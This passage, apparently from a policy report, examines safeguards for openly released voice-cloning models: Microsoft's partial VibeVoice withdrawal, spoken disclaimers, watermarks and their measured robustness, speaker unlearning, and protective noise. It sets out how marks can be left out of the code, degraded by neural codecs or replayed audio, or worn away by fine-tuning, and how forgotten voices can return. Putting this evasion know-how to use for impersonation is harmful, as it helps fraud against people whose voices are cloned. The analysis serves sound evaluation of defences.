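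Despite the withdrawal, a good part of the release stayed online:

| Part | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| VibeVoice-1.5B weights | Still on Microsoft's own page in August 2026 |
| VibeVoice-Large weights | Deleted, with the link marked "Disabled" |
| Code for generating speech | Removed from the repository |
| Installation guide | Replaced by the words "Disabled due to widespread misuse" |
| Online demo of VibeVoice-1.5B | Disabled |

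The remaining weights for Microsoft's *VibeVoice-1.5B* appear to include everything needed for cloning. The repository holds 5.41 gigabytes. The model card's figures for the language model, the two encoders, the decoder and the network that generates the sound add up to about 2.6 billion parameters, which would take up about 5.3 gigabytes at two bytes each. There is therefore no sign that Microsoft removed the encoders.

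Microsoft kept the smaller model, which is odd if its concern was impersonation. That model is easier to run at home, and in Microsoft's own test it copied voices almost as closely as the open model MaskGCT. Microsoft recommended the larger model in its documentation because it was more stable, particularly in Chinese. Deleting the larger model probably hurt podcast makers more than scammers, who need only a short burst of speech. Microsoft did not explain the choice in its statement.

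Microsoft disclosed almost nothing about the misuse. Its statement mentions "instances", while the documentation page *VibeVoice-TTS* calls the misuse "widespread". Neither gives the number of cases, the type of misuse or how the team found out. Developers of open voice models rarely confirm that misuse has happened, so even a rough breakdown into celebrity parodies, harassment and attempted fraud would have been valuable evidence about the harm that open release adds.

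Other people had downloaded the files before Microsoft acted. The MIT licence has no clause for revoking permission, so they could lawfully republish them. The developer who backed up the code had also saved the weights, and announced unofficial fine-tuning software two days after the deletion.

VibeVoice-Large was available for more than a week, but withdrawing it sooner might not have stopped copies from spreading. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required safety test. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already downloaded the model and re-uploaded it.

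Withdrawal can still reduce casual misuse, because most people use the official page if there is one. In July 2026, Microsoft's model list showed about 35,100 monthly downloads for VibeVoice-1.5B, while one outside copy had 13. Copies of a deleted model will be downloaded more often than that, but a casual user first has to find one and decide whether to trust it.

Offering a safer replacement may matter more. VibeVoice-Realtime, the later version without a voice encoder, had about 649,000 downloads a month, 18 times as many as VibeVoice-1.5B. This suggests that many people can manage without voice cloning, though it doesn't show that they gave it up willingly, because the later version is also smaller and faster.

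### VibeVoice's safeguards on a user's own computer

Microsoft had anticipated this kind of misuse. In the model card, Peng and colleagues ruled out imitating a real person without "explicit, recorded consent", for example to demand a ransom or get past voice authentication. They also ruled out live voice conversion on phone and video calls. The card describes the release as "not intended or licensed" for these uses. But the MIT licence attached to the same files allows use "without restriction", so it is doubtful whether the exclusions have any legal force.

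The card also describes three technical safeguards: a spoken disclaimer, a watermark, and logs of users' requests.

The software adds a spoken disclaimer, such as "This segment was generated by AI", to every audio file. The disclaimer works well for honest podcast producers, but someone who wants to deceive listeners can cut it out with any audio editor, even if they don't know how to change the code.

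Cutting a sentence out of a recording doesn't remove the watermark from the rest, though a user may be able to switch the watermark off beforehand. A watermark is useful only to someone who can check for it. The card directs people who want to verify a recording to Microsoft's contact address, which doesn't help a grandparent during a call from a cloned voice. The watermark could help investigators afterwards if somebody recorded the call.

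Microsoft can log only the requests that reach its own servers, such as those sent to an online demo. A developer could write software that reports each request over the internet, but a user could disconnect the computer or delete the reporting code.

Even when a model runs on a server, Microsoft could learn little from the logs it described. It stored each request as a hash, a short code calculated from the request's contents. Identical requests produce the same code, so the company could spot someone generating one script hundreds of times, but it couldn't read the script from the code. With an ordinary hash, changing a single word produces a completely different code, so a scammer who inserted each victim's name would leave apparently unrelated entries unless the company also logged something that identified the user.

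Microsoft said it would publish aggregated statistics from these logs every quarter. Neither the model card nor the front page of the repository contains any. The statistics would have covered only people who used Microsoft's servers, who were the least likely to be misusing the model.

### What model-sharing sites can remove

A site such as Hugging Face can delete files, shut down demos on its servers and close accounts. Unlike a developer, it can remove copies that other people have uploaded there. It cannot remove files from people's own disks or from other sites.

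Hosts can act under their own rules or in response to complaints, even when the law doesn't require it. A developer's licence affects how strong its complaint will be. A developer that forbids redistribution can argue that an uploaded copy infringes its copyright. Microsoft and Kyutai largely gave up that argument by choosing the MIT and CC BY licences, so they would have to persuade the host that the copy breaks the site's rules.

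A host can find exact copies of a model by comparing file fingerprints, which work like the hashes in Microsoft's logs. But quantising or fine-tuning a model changes its files, so the fingerprints no longer match. Someone then has to recognise the model from its name, structure or output.

Models that imitate celebrities are easier to find because people who share them usually label them with the celebrity's name. Weights.gg, a San Francisco startup, ran a kind of social network where users created and shared models that copied the voices of Taylor Swift, Samuel L. Jackson, Donald Trump and many others. Biometric Update's *OpenAI quietly acquires AI voice cloning startup Weights.gg* reported that the company announced its closure in March 2026. All its services and content went offline on 1 April.

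The New York Times reported that OpenAI had bought Weights.gg, including its intellectual property. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Adds Voice AI Startup Weights.gg to Its Stable* dates that report to 15 May. The Decoder's *OpenAI bought a voice cloning startup famous for celebrity imitations* (2026) notes that the Times relied on two anonymous sources. The later articles repeat the Times's account without independently confirming it. The price is unknown. Weights.gg had raised roughly $4 million and had about six employees, who now work in different parts of OpenAI. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has no plans for a similar product.

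The closure removed an entire catalogue at once. Removing it through complaints about individual voices would have required a very large number of complaints. But the company shut itself down, so the closure is not evidence that complaints work or that hosts enforce their rules. Users who had already downloaded a model could keep it.

Zero-shot cloning also makes such catalogues less important. Someone who wants a celebrity's voice can now give a general cloning model a few seconds of an interview instead of looking for a file made from hours of recordings. A general model doesn't have the celebrity's name on it, so there is no particular file for the celebrity to complain about or the host to remove.

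## Watermarks in openly released speech models

A watermark can leave a trace in the audio that shows which model produced a recording, such as that of a scam call. Licences, access gates and withdrawals leave no such trace. Several developers of open voice models add a watermark by default, but whether a downloaded copy still adds it depends on which part of the release applies it.

### How developers train a watermark

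Most modern systems use two neural networks trained together: an embedder, which adds a faint signal to speech, and a detector, which finds it. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes AudioSeal, a well-documented early example. AudioSeal's embedder takes a speech waveform s and produces a second waveform δ of the same length. The marked audio is s + δ. The detector estimates the probability that the mark is present at each of the 16,000 samples in a second of audio, so it can pick out a few seconds of generated speech inside a longer genuine recording.

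During training, the marked audio passes through simulated distortions before it reaches the detector. In each one-second clip, the team chose five 0.1-second stretches and usually replaced the marked audio there with the original, silence or other speech. This taught the detector to find where the mark starts and stops. The team then applied an edit such as noise, an echo, a filter or MP3 compression, favoring the edits that the detector handled worst. If the embedder hides its signal in detail that compression removes, the detector fails, and training adjusts both networks. The embedder learns to put the signal where it will survive, but only against the kinds of damage simulated in training.

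Training reduces a weighted sum of errors, called losses:

L = 0.1 L₁ + 2 L_spec + 4 L_adv + 10 L_loud + 10 L_loc + L_dec

The first four terms keep the mark inaudible:

- L₁ is the average size of δ.
- L_spec is the difference between the spectrograms of the marked and original audio (charts of energy by pitch and time).
- L_adv rises when another network can tell the marked audio from the original.
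- L_loud compares the loudness of δ with that of the speech in the same frequency band at the same moment, and gives most weight to the places where δ stands out.

L_loud relies on auditory masking, which means that a loud sound hides a quieter one close to it in pitch and time.

The other two terms make the mark readable. L_loc is the detector's average error over the T samples of a clip:

L_loc = −(1/T) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

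Here y is 1 for a marked sample and 0 for an unmarked one, and p is the detector's estimate of the probability that the sample is marked. A marked sample adds 0.11 to the sum if p is 90%, and 2.3 if p is 10%. L_dec applies the same formula to the bits of an optional 16-bit message, which can identify the model that produced the audio.

The two groups of terms conflict because a stronger mark is easier both to find and to hear. AudioSeal balanced them well for its time. Listeners rated marked speech at 77.1 out of 100 and the original recordings at 80.5, a difference smaller than the margin of error.

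### Marks added by a separate step

Chatterbox, CSM and Miso TTS, three open models that can clone voices, all finish generating the speech before a separate program watermarks it. isaiahbjork's *csm voice cloning*, an outside developer's adaptation of the code for Sesame's CSM, shows this order. The decoder turns the model's tokens into a waveform, and the next instruction passes that waveform to SilentCipher, a watermarking model with its own weights. In a comment, CSM's developers ask users to be "a responsible AI citizen" and leave the watermarking in place. They can only ask, because nothing in CSM's own weights produces the mark.

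Miso TTS, an English model with about 8 billion parameters, has a similar design to CSM and uses the same watermarking program, SilentCipher. According to Miso Labs' *Miso TTS 8B*, the software watermarks its output by default and downloads SilentCipher separately the first time it runs. The paper *SilentCipher* describes the program as the first deep-learning watermark to use a model of human hearing to limit the strength of the hidden signal.

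Chatterbox uses PerTh, a watermark made by its developer, Resemble AI. Jin (2026) wrote in *Chatterbox Multilingual v3* that every self-hosted copy adds PerTh by default at the final stage of generation. But the weights also work without the watermark. The same announcement offers them in a package from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and customers who use that package have to ask Resemble for a key if they want PerTh.

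Resemble AI's *Chatterbox TTS* claims "nearly 100% detection accuracy" after MP3 compression and common edits, but Resemble's *PerTh Watermarker* acknowledges that no watermark is "unconditionally unremovable". Jin said that Resemble had not yet published systematic tests of the watermark against deliberate removal. Such tests may never appear, because Resemble retired Chatterbox commercially in August 2026 and left the code online as an unsupported archive.

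Some researchers add the watermark earlier, while the speech is being generated. *Smark* (Zhang, Li and Gu, 2025) adds the signal while a diffusion model is still refining the spectrogram, which blends it into the speech more smoothly than a later edit would. *Robust Distortion-Free Watermark for Autoregressive Audio Generation Models* (Wu, Milis and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the watermark in the choice of tokens. A secret key and the preceding tokens determine a number between 0 and 1, which steers which group of similar tokens the next one comes from. A detector with the key turns the audio back into tokens and counts how often they fall in the expected group.

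That conversion is unreliable. In one open model, 36 to 43% of the tokens came back different, so Wu and colleagues check groups of similar tokens instead of individual ones, which reduced mismatches to 21–23%. Averaged over all keys, the method leaves the probability of every token unchanged, so it should not make the speech systematically worse. But the rule for choosing tokens is part of the inference code, as Smark's embedder is, and software that runs the same weights with an ordinary rule produces no mark.

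### Marks in the weights

A parameter-level watermark comes from the model's own weights, so there is no separate marking step to leave out. Ren, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *P2Mark*, put one into the decoder. They changed the weights of its layers as follows:

W = W₀ + BSA

To watermark a layer before release, the developer chooses a message, calculates BSA once and adds it to the layer's original weights, W₀. B and A are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than W₀. S is a diagonal matrix, and each message bit set to 1 adds its own learned pattern to the diagonal. The public gets only the sum, W, in which the mark and the original weights are no longer separate. The developer can make another version with a different message without retraining.

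Training has to keep the speech good and the message readable, and these goals sometimes pull the weights in opposite directions. When that happens, P2Mark removes the part of the quality adjustment that would harm the message:

g′ = g_q − [(g_q · g_m) / (g_m · g_m)] g_m

Here g_q is the adjustment that would improve the speech, and g_m is the one that would make the message easier to read. Both quality and accuracy were somewhat worse without this correction.

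Ren and colleagues tested P2Mark on 1,000 clips of 1 to 10 seconds with two kinds of decoder. On unedited audio, the detector read 16-bit messages with an accuracy of 1.00. The watermark lowered PESQ, an automatic quality score that runs up to about 4.6, by 0.04 with both decoders. AudioSeal lowered it by 0.07 or 0.08 in the same test. With 32-bit messages, P2Mark's accuracy stayed at 1.00, but PESQ fell by 0.21 with one decoder and 0.10 with the other. At 64 bits, training failed to converge.

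Ren and colleagues say that users cannot remove the P2Mark watermark, but their tests do not fully support this. They did not test it against attackers who modify the weights directly, which they leave to future work, or after fine-tuning. The watermark may well survive ordinary fine-tuning for a new voice, which often leaves the decoder unchanged, but further training of the decoder could weaken it. The watermark appears only in speech that passes through that decoder.

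P2Mark is still clearly better suited to open weights than a separate watermarking step, because altering a mark in the weights takes some knowledge of machine learning, whereas leaving out a step takes a small change to the code. As with a missing voice encoder, though, one capable person could alter the mark and share the modified weights.

### Marks learned from the training data

In latent watermarking, the developer marks the training recordings, so that a model trained on them produces marked speech. AudioSeal's first author proposed the method later in 2024. Ren and colleagues point out that the developer has to mark the whole training collection, which can lower its quality, and that the method is hard to apply to an existing model. It is also hard to give different versions of a model different marks.

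The signal also has to survive the compression that turns recordings into tokens, or the model never encounters it. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) describes this problem with MusicGen, a music model that the researchers fine-tuned on clips marked with AudioSeal. They tried marking each clip several times so that more of the signal would survive. AudioSeal also shapes its signal to fit each clip, which helps hide it from listeners but gives a model no constant pattern to learn.

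Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LambdaMark*, designed a mark that models learn more easily. They first convert a recording into a series of vectors that represent its high-level content, then shift every vector in the same direction:

δ = α ‖z‖ f

The direction f depends only on the message. The size of the shift depends on α, a small learned factor, and ‖z‖, the average length of the recording's vectors, so recordings with longer vectors are shifted more. Another network turns the shifted vectors back into sound. Because all recordings with the same message are shifted in the same direction, a model trained on them tends to learn the shift as a feature of the speech.

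Li and colleagues detected the mark in audio that had undergone common distortions with 99.92% accuracy on one speech collection and 99.88% on another. They recovered 97.94% and 95.08% of the message bits, respectively. They also detected the mark in the output of three audio models fine-tuned on marked recordings.

The main purpose of this method, unlike a developer's, is to let a voice actor mark her recordings and later show that somebody fine-tuned a model on them. Zero-shot cloning doesn't train the model on the reference clip, so the model can't learn the mark that way. The experiments also show that fine-tuning can add a new mark to a model, which suggests that fine-tuning on unmarked speech could remove an old one.

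| Where the mark is made | Example | Reported accuracy | Quality cost | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate step in the code | AudioSeal, 16 bits | 1.00 of bits on unedited audio | 0.07 to 0.08 PESQ | Unaffected if the step still runs, absent if not |
| Weights | P2Mark, 16 bits | 1.00 of bits on unedited audio | 0.04 PESQ | Not tested |
| Training data | LambdaMark | 99.9% detection after common distortions | Perceptually close to the original, according to Li and colleagues | Detectable in three models fine-tuned on marked audio |

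### What the marks survive

Developers usually test their own watermark against the distortions they trained it on. *SoK* (Wen, Innuganti and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison, testing nine schemes against 22 types of distortion in 109 settings, with more than 200,000 watermarked clips of speech and music. None of the schemes survived every distortion, even though the study assumed attackers who knew nothing about how the watermark worked.

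Wen and colleagues sorted the distortions into three groups. Signal-level changes, such as noise and compression, alter the file directly, and most developers had tested these. Physical changes come from playing the audio through a loudspeaker and recording it again, and none of the developers had claimed that their marks would survive this. This matters for phone scams because a caller may hold a phone up to a computer. The third group is changes made by AI models, such as voice conversion. Only one scheme's developers had tested any of these.

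AI-based compression has become a particular weakness. Juvela (2026), in *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking*, tested 1,000 speech clips with neural audio codecs. The study also trained new watermarks with such codecs as the simulated distortion. The detector's loss was

L_W = E[(1 − D(C(x)))² + D(C(x_w))²]

where x is the original audio, x_w the marked audio, C the codec and D the detector's score, which should be 1 for unmarked audio and 0 for marked audio. E means the average over clips.

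The table gives the percentage of marked clips that each detector found when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked clips. A result near 1% means the detector did no better than chance. WavMark is another older watermark that works as a separate step. The last column gives results for Juvela's best all-round version, which was trained with two efficient codecs.

| Distortion | AudioSeal | WavMark | Trained with two neural codecs |
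|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 96.8 |
| MP3 at 64 kilobits per second | 100 | 100 | 96.9 |
| Background noise | 99.9 | 98.3 | 88.5 |
| Loss of sound above 4 kilohertz | 100 | 100 | 69.4 |
| Room echo | 81.7 | 100 | 25.4 |
| Two widely used neural codecs | 62.7 to 100 | 0.5 to 99.4 | 97.9 to 98.0 |
| Four other neural codecs | 0.9 to 2.2 | 0.2 to 2.2 | 62.6 to 83.6 |

AudioSeal and WavMark survive nearly all ordinary handling but fail almost completely against four of the six codecs. This fits Kyutai's reason for withholding its voice encoder instead of adding a watermark. Alexandre Défossez helped develop both AudioSeal and Kyutai TTS.

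The new watermark does much better against neural codecs without an obvious loss of sound quality. On a scale from −3 to 3, listeners rated watermarked speech 0.09 below the original recordings, with a margin of error of 0.30. But training against one kind of damage evidently doesn't protect against another. The new watermark is worse at surviving room echo and the loss of high frequencies, both of which are likely when someone plays a clone over the phone.

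P2Mark and AudioSeal are vulnerable to different kinds of audio processing. Ren and colleagues measured the share of message bits the detector read correctly, where 0.50 is chance. P2Mark scored 0.98 to 0.99 after MP3 compression, but 0.72 to 0.76 when only sound between 500 and 1,500 hertz remained, a test in which AudioSeal scored 1.00. After AAC compression, AudioSeal scored 0.63 and P2Mark scored 1.00. Ren and colleagues suspect that P2Mark's signal lies mostly in the high frequencies. They did not test removing sound above about 3.4 kilohertz, as a phone line does.

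A developer who finds a weakness in an open model's watermark can fix it only in the next release, because copies that people have already downloaded will keep producing the old watermark.

### False alarms

A detector that reads 16 bits will always get some 16-bit result, even from a recording with no mark. If those bits behave like coin tosses, the chance that they exactly match one particular message is 1 in 2¹⁶, or 1 in 65,536. A platform that scans 10 million unmarked clips should expect about

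10,000,000 / 65,536 ≈ 153

false matches.

Exact matching also misses many marked clips, because distortion flips bits. Suppose the detector reads each bit correctly 98% of the time, as it did for one version of P2Mark after MP3 compression. If the errors are independent, it reads all 16 bits correctly in only 0.98¹⁶, or 72%, of marked clips. The obvious remedy is to accept messages with a few wrong bits. The chance of a false match when up to k of n bits may be wrong is

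p = [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits are wrong. There are 16 ways to get one bit of 16 wrong, so accepting a single error multiplies the false matches by 17.

| Wrong bits accepted, of 16 | False matches in 10 million unmarked clips | Marked clips found at 98% bit accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 153 | 72% |
| 1 | 2,594 | 96% |
| 2 | 20,905 | 99.6% |
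| 3 | 106,354 | 99.98% |

If the platform also receives 1,000 marked clips, it finds about 724 of them with exact matching and raises 153 false alarms, so most alerts are correct. If it accepts up to two wrong bits, it finds 996, but fewer than one in twenty alerts is correct.

A longer message largely solves the problem of false matches. Accepting up to four wrong bits in 32 allows the same proportion of errors as accepting two in 16, but produces only about 97 false matches in 10 million clips. With P2Mark, however, the longer message reduces audio quality more.

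Checking a clip against many messages produces more false matches. If 1,000 developers each register their own 16-bit message, exact matching against all of them gives about 153,000 false matches instead of 153. AudioSeal first gives a separate score for whether any mark is present, so it doesn't rely on the message alone. San Roman and colleagues argue that this matters because earlier systems never trained their decoders on unmarked audio, which made their detection rates unreliable. On real recordings, the bits may not behave like coin tosses, so a developer has to measure the false-alarm rate on a large collection of unmarked speech.

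Even a low false-positive rate can be too high at scale. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that processes a billion clips a day. If its detector wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff have a million clips to review every day. By contrast, if police examining a single voicemail accept up to two wrong bits, an unmarked recording will falsely match only about once in 480 times, so a match is useful as a lead but not enough to convict anyone.

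### What a mark can prove

A correctly detected mark is good evidence that the audio passed through a particular marking program or set of weights, but it doesn't show who made the recording or whether the speaker agreed. A PerTh mark shows only that Chatterbox generated the audio, not which version was used or which customer used it. Jin said that Resemble was working on identifying both, but that was before the company retired the model.

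A watermark in the weights could in principle identify who downloaded a model. P2Mark lets a developer change the watermark's message without retraining, so a gated repository could give each user a copy with its own message. A 16-bit message allows only 65,536 distinct copies, fewer than Voxtral's downloads in one month. If nearly every possible message were in use, the message decoded from an unmarked recording would almost always match somebody's copy. A 32-bit message would make the scheme more practical, but it would still identify only the original downloader, who may have shared the file or had it stolen.

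People can also add a watermark to audio that no model generated. CSM's marking function accepts any recording, and its key, a list of five numbers, is public. Someone could therefore add CSM's mark to a genuine recording that incriminates them and claim that it is fake. The code includes a warning that the public key is "not secure" and an instruction to choose a private one when building CSM into other applications. A private key makes forgery harder, but CSM's standard checking script then reports the audio as "Not watermarked" because it looks only for the public key.

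The grandparent on the phone can't run a detector, so the phone company or an app would have to analyse the call as it happens. AudioSeal's detector is fast enough for live audio, but it finds only AudioSeal's marks. A phone company would also need a detector for PerTh, another for SilentCipher with every relevant key, and Microsoft's help with VibeVoice. Jin mentioned work on a common library for several developers' watermarks. Without one, checks are most realistic afterwards, when a bank, a platform or the police have a recording and time to examine it.

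An investigator learns very little when the detector finds no watermark. The speaker may be human, the model may never have had a watermark, the user may have run it without the marking step, or compression may have removed the mark. Suppose half of the suspicious recordings that reach an investigator are fake and a tenth of the fakes carry a readable mark. Of 100 recordings, 5 are marked. Of the other 95, 45 are fake, so a negative result lowers the chance of a fake only from 50% to 47%. A bank clerk or journalist does harm by taking "no watermark found" to mean that the recording is real.

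Defenders of watermarks reply that many people who misuse a model are careless and will keep the default settings. Resemble AI claims only that PerTh sets the bar "well above casual attacks". There is some evidence that developers who build on these models keep the watermark. isaiahbjork's cloning tool keeps CSM's watermarking step. BigBlueCeiling's *MisoTTS bf16*, a repackaged version of Miso TTS, still marks its output, and so does multimodalart's *Miso TTS 8B*, a web page where visitors can clone a voice from a clip. People who use these models in the easiest way will often produce marked audio without thinking about it.

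The reply is convincing for some kinds of misuse. A pupil who fakes a teacher's voice, or an employee with a grudge against a colleague, may well use the first tool that works. The result is usually a file that other people share, so an investigator can test it for a watermark. A gang that runs distress scams has more reason to choose an unmarked model, and often leaves no recording.

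## Making a model or a recording resist copying of a given voice

Researchers have tried to protect particular people, such as an actor who objects to being cloned. Some change the model before release so that it fails to copy that actor's voice. Others change the actor's recordings before they go online so that cloning models in general fail to copy the voice from them. These methods differ from withholding a voice encoder, which stops a released model from copying anybody, and from watermarking, which helps only after somebody has made a copy.

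### Leaving people out of the training data

The simplest change to a model is to train it without recordings of the person who objects to being copied. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Not Mimic My Voice*, using their own version of Voicebox, the model that Meta withheld in 2023. They trained one model on about 50,000 hours of speech from some 7,000 people and another from scratch on the same data without ten of those people. When given clips of those ten, the original model produced clones with an average speaker similarity of 0.708, and the retrained model produced clones with an average of 0.687.

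Excluding a person's voice from the training data makes so little difference because the model copies the voice from the reference clip. The excluded voice is mostly a new combination of features, such as pitch, resonance and accent, that the model learned from other people's voices.

Leaving people out of the training data still respects the wishes of those who don't want to contribute to a product, and it may make their voices slightly easier to suppress later. *Speech Generation Speaker Poisoning* (Lertpetchpun, Trachu and colleagues, 2026) found that voices in the training data were somewhat harder to suppress than voices outside it.

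### Teaching a model to use a different voice

Speaker-identity unlearning means training a finished model further so that it stops copying chosen people. For their ten speakers, Kim and colleagues had about 20 minutes of audio each and kept 5 minutes of it for testing. Their best method uses the fact that Voicebox, given a text but no clip, speaks in a random voice that changes from one attempt to the next:

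1. An untouched copy of the model reads a text aloud in a random voice.
2. The model in training gets the same text with a clip of a forgotten speaker, and learns to match the random voice instead of the clip.
3. In between, it practises on clips of other speakers in the usual way, so that it can still copy them.

The goal of the second step is θ⁻(x, y) ≈ θ(y), where θ is the original model, θ⁻ the new one, x the forgotten speaker's clip and y the text. Training minimises

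L = 0.2 L_retain + 0.8 L_forget

L_forget is the error in matching the random voice, and L_retain is the ordinary error on everyone else. The voice has to be random because a fixed disguise, such as a higher pitch, would be easy to reverse.

Similarity for the ten forgotten speakers fell from 0.708 to 0.169, while for other speakers it barely changed (0.649 to 0.631). Pairs of real recordings from the same person averaged 0.66 on this scale. Pairs from different people averaged 0.09, and a quarter of them scored above 0.17. The new model's output therefore resembled the forgotten speakers about as much as a stranger with a fairly similar voice would. In a test with 25 listeners, the average rating for similarity to the forgotten speakers dropped from 4.44 out of 5 to 1.28.

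The method also worked on a speaker who was not in the training data, lowering similarity from 0.678 to 0.186. This matters because most people who object to being cloned will never have been in a given model's training data. The method had little effect on the cloning of other people who sound like a forgotten speaker. For speakers whose clips scored above 0.40 for similarity to a forgotten speaker's, the similarity of their own clones fell from 0.637 to 0.622.

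### From ten people to everyone who objects

Kim and colleagues removed all ten voices at once, but in practice people would object at different times, over months or years. *Continual Speaker Identity Unlearning with Minimal Interference* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same method to one person after another. The similarity between the model's output and the first person's voice fell to 0.164, then rose to 0.612 when the model was trained to forget the second person. A developer could prevent this by retraining on everyone's recordings each time, but it would then have to keep the recordings of people who had asked for deletion.

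Their own method, CORTIS, lets the developer delete each person's recordings after use. It trains only the 30% of the weights that matter most for forgetting the new person, and adjusts each change to those weights:

δ ← δ − UUᵀδ

Here δ is the proposed change and the columns of U are the main directions in which earlier rounds moved the weights. The formula removes the part of the change that lies along those directions, because it could undo the earlier forgetting. Over five requests, similarity for every forgotten voice stayed below 0.2. The method also made the model worse at cloning retained speakers, whose similarity had dropped from 0.649 to 0.557 by the third request.

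Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried to make another model, StyleTTS2, forget larger groups of speakers. They measured how often a clone of a retained speaker scored as more similar to its source clip than a clone of a forgotten speaker, where 50% means the model clones both groups equally closely. Their best results were 95% with one forgotten speaker, 77% with fifteen and 64% with a hundred. With a hundred voices to avoid, pushing the output away from one tends to push it towards another.

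How well the original method works may also depend on the model. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, rebuilt it for the open model F5-TTS. After 430 hours of training on two graphics cards, similarity for forgotten speakers fell only from 0.657 to 0.510, and the model became worse at copying everyone else. Their alternative, TruS, requires no training and only one recording of the objector. As the model generates speech, TruS finds what distinguishes the objector's voice from an average of 30 other speakers and subtracts it from the model's internal activations.

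| Method | Model | People forgotten | Similarity, forgotten | Similarity, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, Kim and colleagues | Voicebox | 10 at once | 0.708 → 0.169 | 0.649 → 0.631 |
| CORTIS | Voicebox | 3 in turn | 0.754 → 0.148 | 0.649 → 0.557 |
| Kim, Kim and colleagues' method, rebuilt | F5-TTS | 10 at once | 0.657 → 0.510 | 0.678 → 0.549 |
| TruS | F5-TTS | 10 | 0.657 → 0.477 | Unchanged |

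TruS and filters that refuse clips of listed people suit a hosted service better than an open release, because a user who has the weights can run the model without the extra step. Such filters can also be badly inaccurate. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues listed one person and used the standard threshold for a match, the filter seems to have rejected nearly everyone's clips. Similarity for unlisted people fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the same as for the listed person.

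Open release also means that unlearning protects only people who object before the weights go out, when most people haven't heard of the model. Better training can't solve this, because the developer can protect later objectors only in the next version.

### Further training can bring a voice back

Kim, Kim and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning could undo the unlearning. With 15 minutes of audio from each forgotten speaker, similarity rose to 0.735, slightly above its level before unlearning, but with one minute each it stayed at 0.162. They argue that the first result is not a true recovery, because the model lost much of its ability to copy anyone else, and that an attacker with that much audio could have trained another speech model instead. That is true, but the attacker can still copy the forgotten speaker's voice either way.

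The one-minute result is more encouraging, because a criminal often has only a short clip of a private person's voice. But it comes from a single set-up, and the experiment with successive requests suggests that the forgetting is shallow. The first voice came back even though nobody was trying to restore it and the later training used none of that person's recordings. CORTIS prevents this when the developer does the training, but Kim, Kang and colleagues did not test it against people who deliberately retrain released weights, and they call that an important open problem.

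A tamper-resistant model would keep its restrictions even when a user trains it further. There seem to be no published results for a speech model built to do this.

A developer could still use unlearning for a short list of celebrities, much like the "no-go" list OpenAI proposed for its hosted service. This would hinder people who use the downloaded model without modifying it to make fake endorsements. But celebrities have the most recordings online, so their voices would be the easiest to restore. Unlearning would better protect a private person with a minute of audio online, but that person is very unlikely to be on the list.

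### Adding noise to the recording

Protective noise is a faint signal that someone adds to a recording before publishing it, to disrupt voice cloning while keeping the recording listenable. AntiFake (Yu, Zhai and Zhang, 2023), an early system, finds a speaker who sounds very different and adjusts the noise until a voice encoder matches the recording to that speaker. According to the survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025), AntiFake uses several models to design the noise so that the protection also works against other models.

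A clone made from such a recording sounds like the wrong person but may be perfectly clear. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, tried to make the clone unusable as well, including when an attacker fine-tunes a model on the protected recordings. They adjust the noise against one open speech model to minimise

L = L_mel + 10 L_noise + 0.05 L_perception

- L_mel is the difference between the protected recording and the speech that the model generates from it. If the noise already makes this error small, a model that trains on the recording has little left to learn.
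- L_noise is the difference between the generated speech and random noise, so reducing it pushes the clone towards a hiss.
- L_perception measures how much the recording has changed for a human listener.

The protection is audible. Eighty listeners rated the naturalness of protected recordings at 3.19 out of 5. In another part of the survey, they rated the quality of unprotected recordings at 4.76. Almost all (98%) thought the protected and original recordings came from the same speaker. The sound quality may be good enough for a video filmed on a phone, but hardly for a narrator's audition tape.

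*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) limits how audible the added noise is more directly. Its program calculates how loud the noise can be at each pitch and moment while the speech still masks it. After every adjustment, it cuts the noise back to that limit or a set margin above it. This removes the slow search for a balance between protection and quality, making the program up to 45 times faster than earlier methods. *Enkidu* (2025) is designed to protect speech in real time.

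All these systems need a model to design the noise against, so open weights let anyone build and test this kind of protection without asking a developer for access.

### How well the noise holds up

People who publish recordings can't know which model a criminal will use, so the noise has to work on models it wasn't designed for. Zhang and colleagues tested this with five zero-shot cloning models. The similarity of F5-TTS's clones fell from 0.885 to 0.094, while the most resistant model, FishSpeech, still reached 0.301. Xu's tests are less informative about this because they used the voice encoders of the same four models the noise was designed to fool.

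Fine-tuning on protected recordings also gave poor results. In a test with the model used to design the noise, SafeSpeech reduced similarity from 0.604 to 0.204. AntiFake did nearly as well, at 0.254, although Zhang and colleagues say that earlier methods can't withstand fine-tuning. The two methods differed more in how many words of the output a speech recogniser got wrong, with an error rate of almost 100% for SafeSpeech and 49% for AntiFake.

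Ordinary audio processing weakens SafeSpeech's protection. The clones' average similarity to the real voice rose from 0.204 to 0.261 after compression and to 0.284 after noise removal. Zhang and colleagues count any clone above 0.25 as a successful copy, so the average clone succeeded after either kind of processing, and the average FishSpeech clone succeeded without any. They still call SafeSpeech highly robust. Even after processing, the clones were much worse copies than a criminal would get from a clean recording.

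*SceneGuard* (2025) describes the loss of protection from noise removal as 42% and concludes that inaudible noise is too fragile. The percentage exaggerates the loss because it compares the 0.08 rise in similarity with the similarity that remained under protection. Protection had lowered similarity by 0.40, so noise removal undid about a fifth of the benefit. *SceneGuard* proposes audible background sound that suits the scene, which is harder to remove, but every listener has to tolerate it.

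The most useful outside test is *RVCBench*, which tried several kinds of protective noise, including SafeSpeech and Enkidu, against open cloning models. Protective noise substantially reduced cloning quality, but so did everyday background noise and other people talking, so part of the benefit may come from the recording simply being worse. Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that the design of the noise matters too, since plain random noise lowered similarity only from 0.604 to 0.472.

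### Who has to do the work

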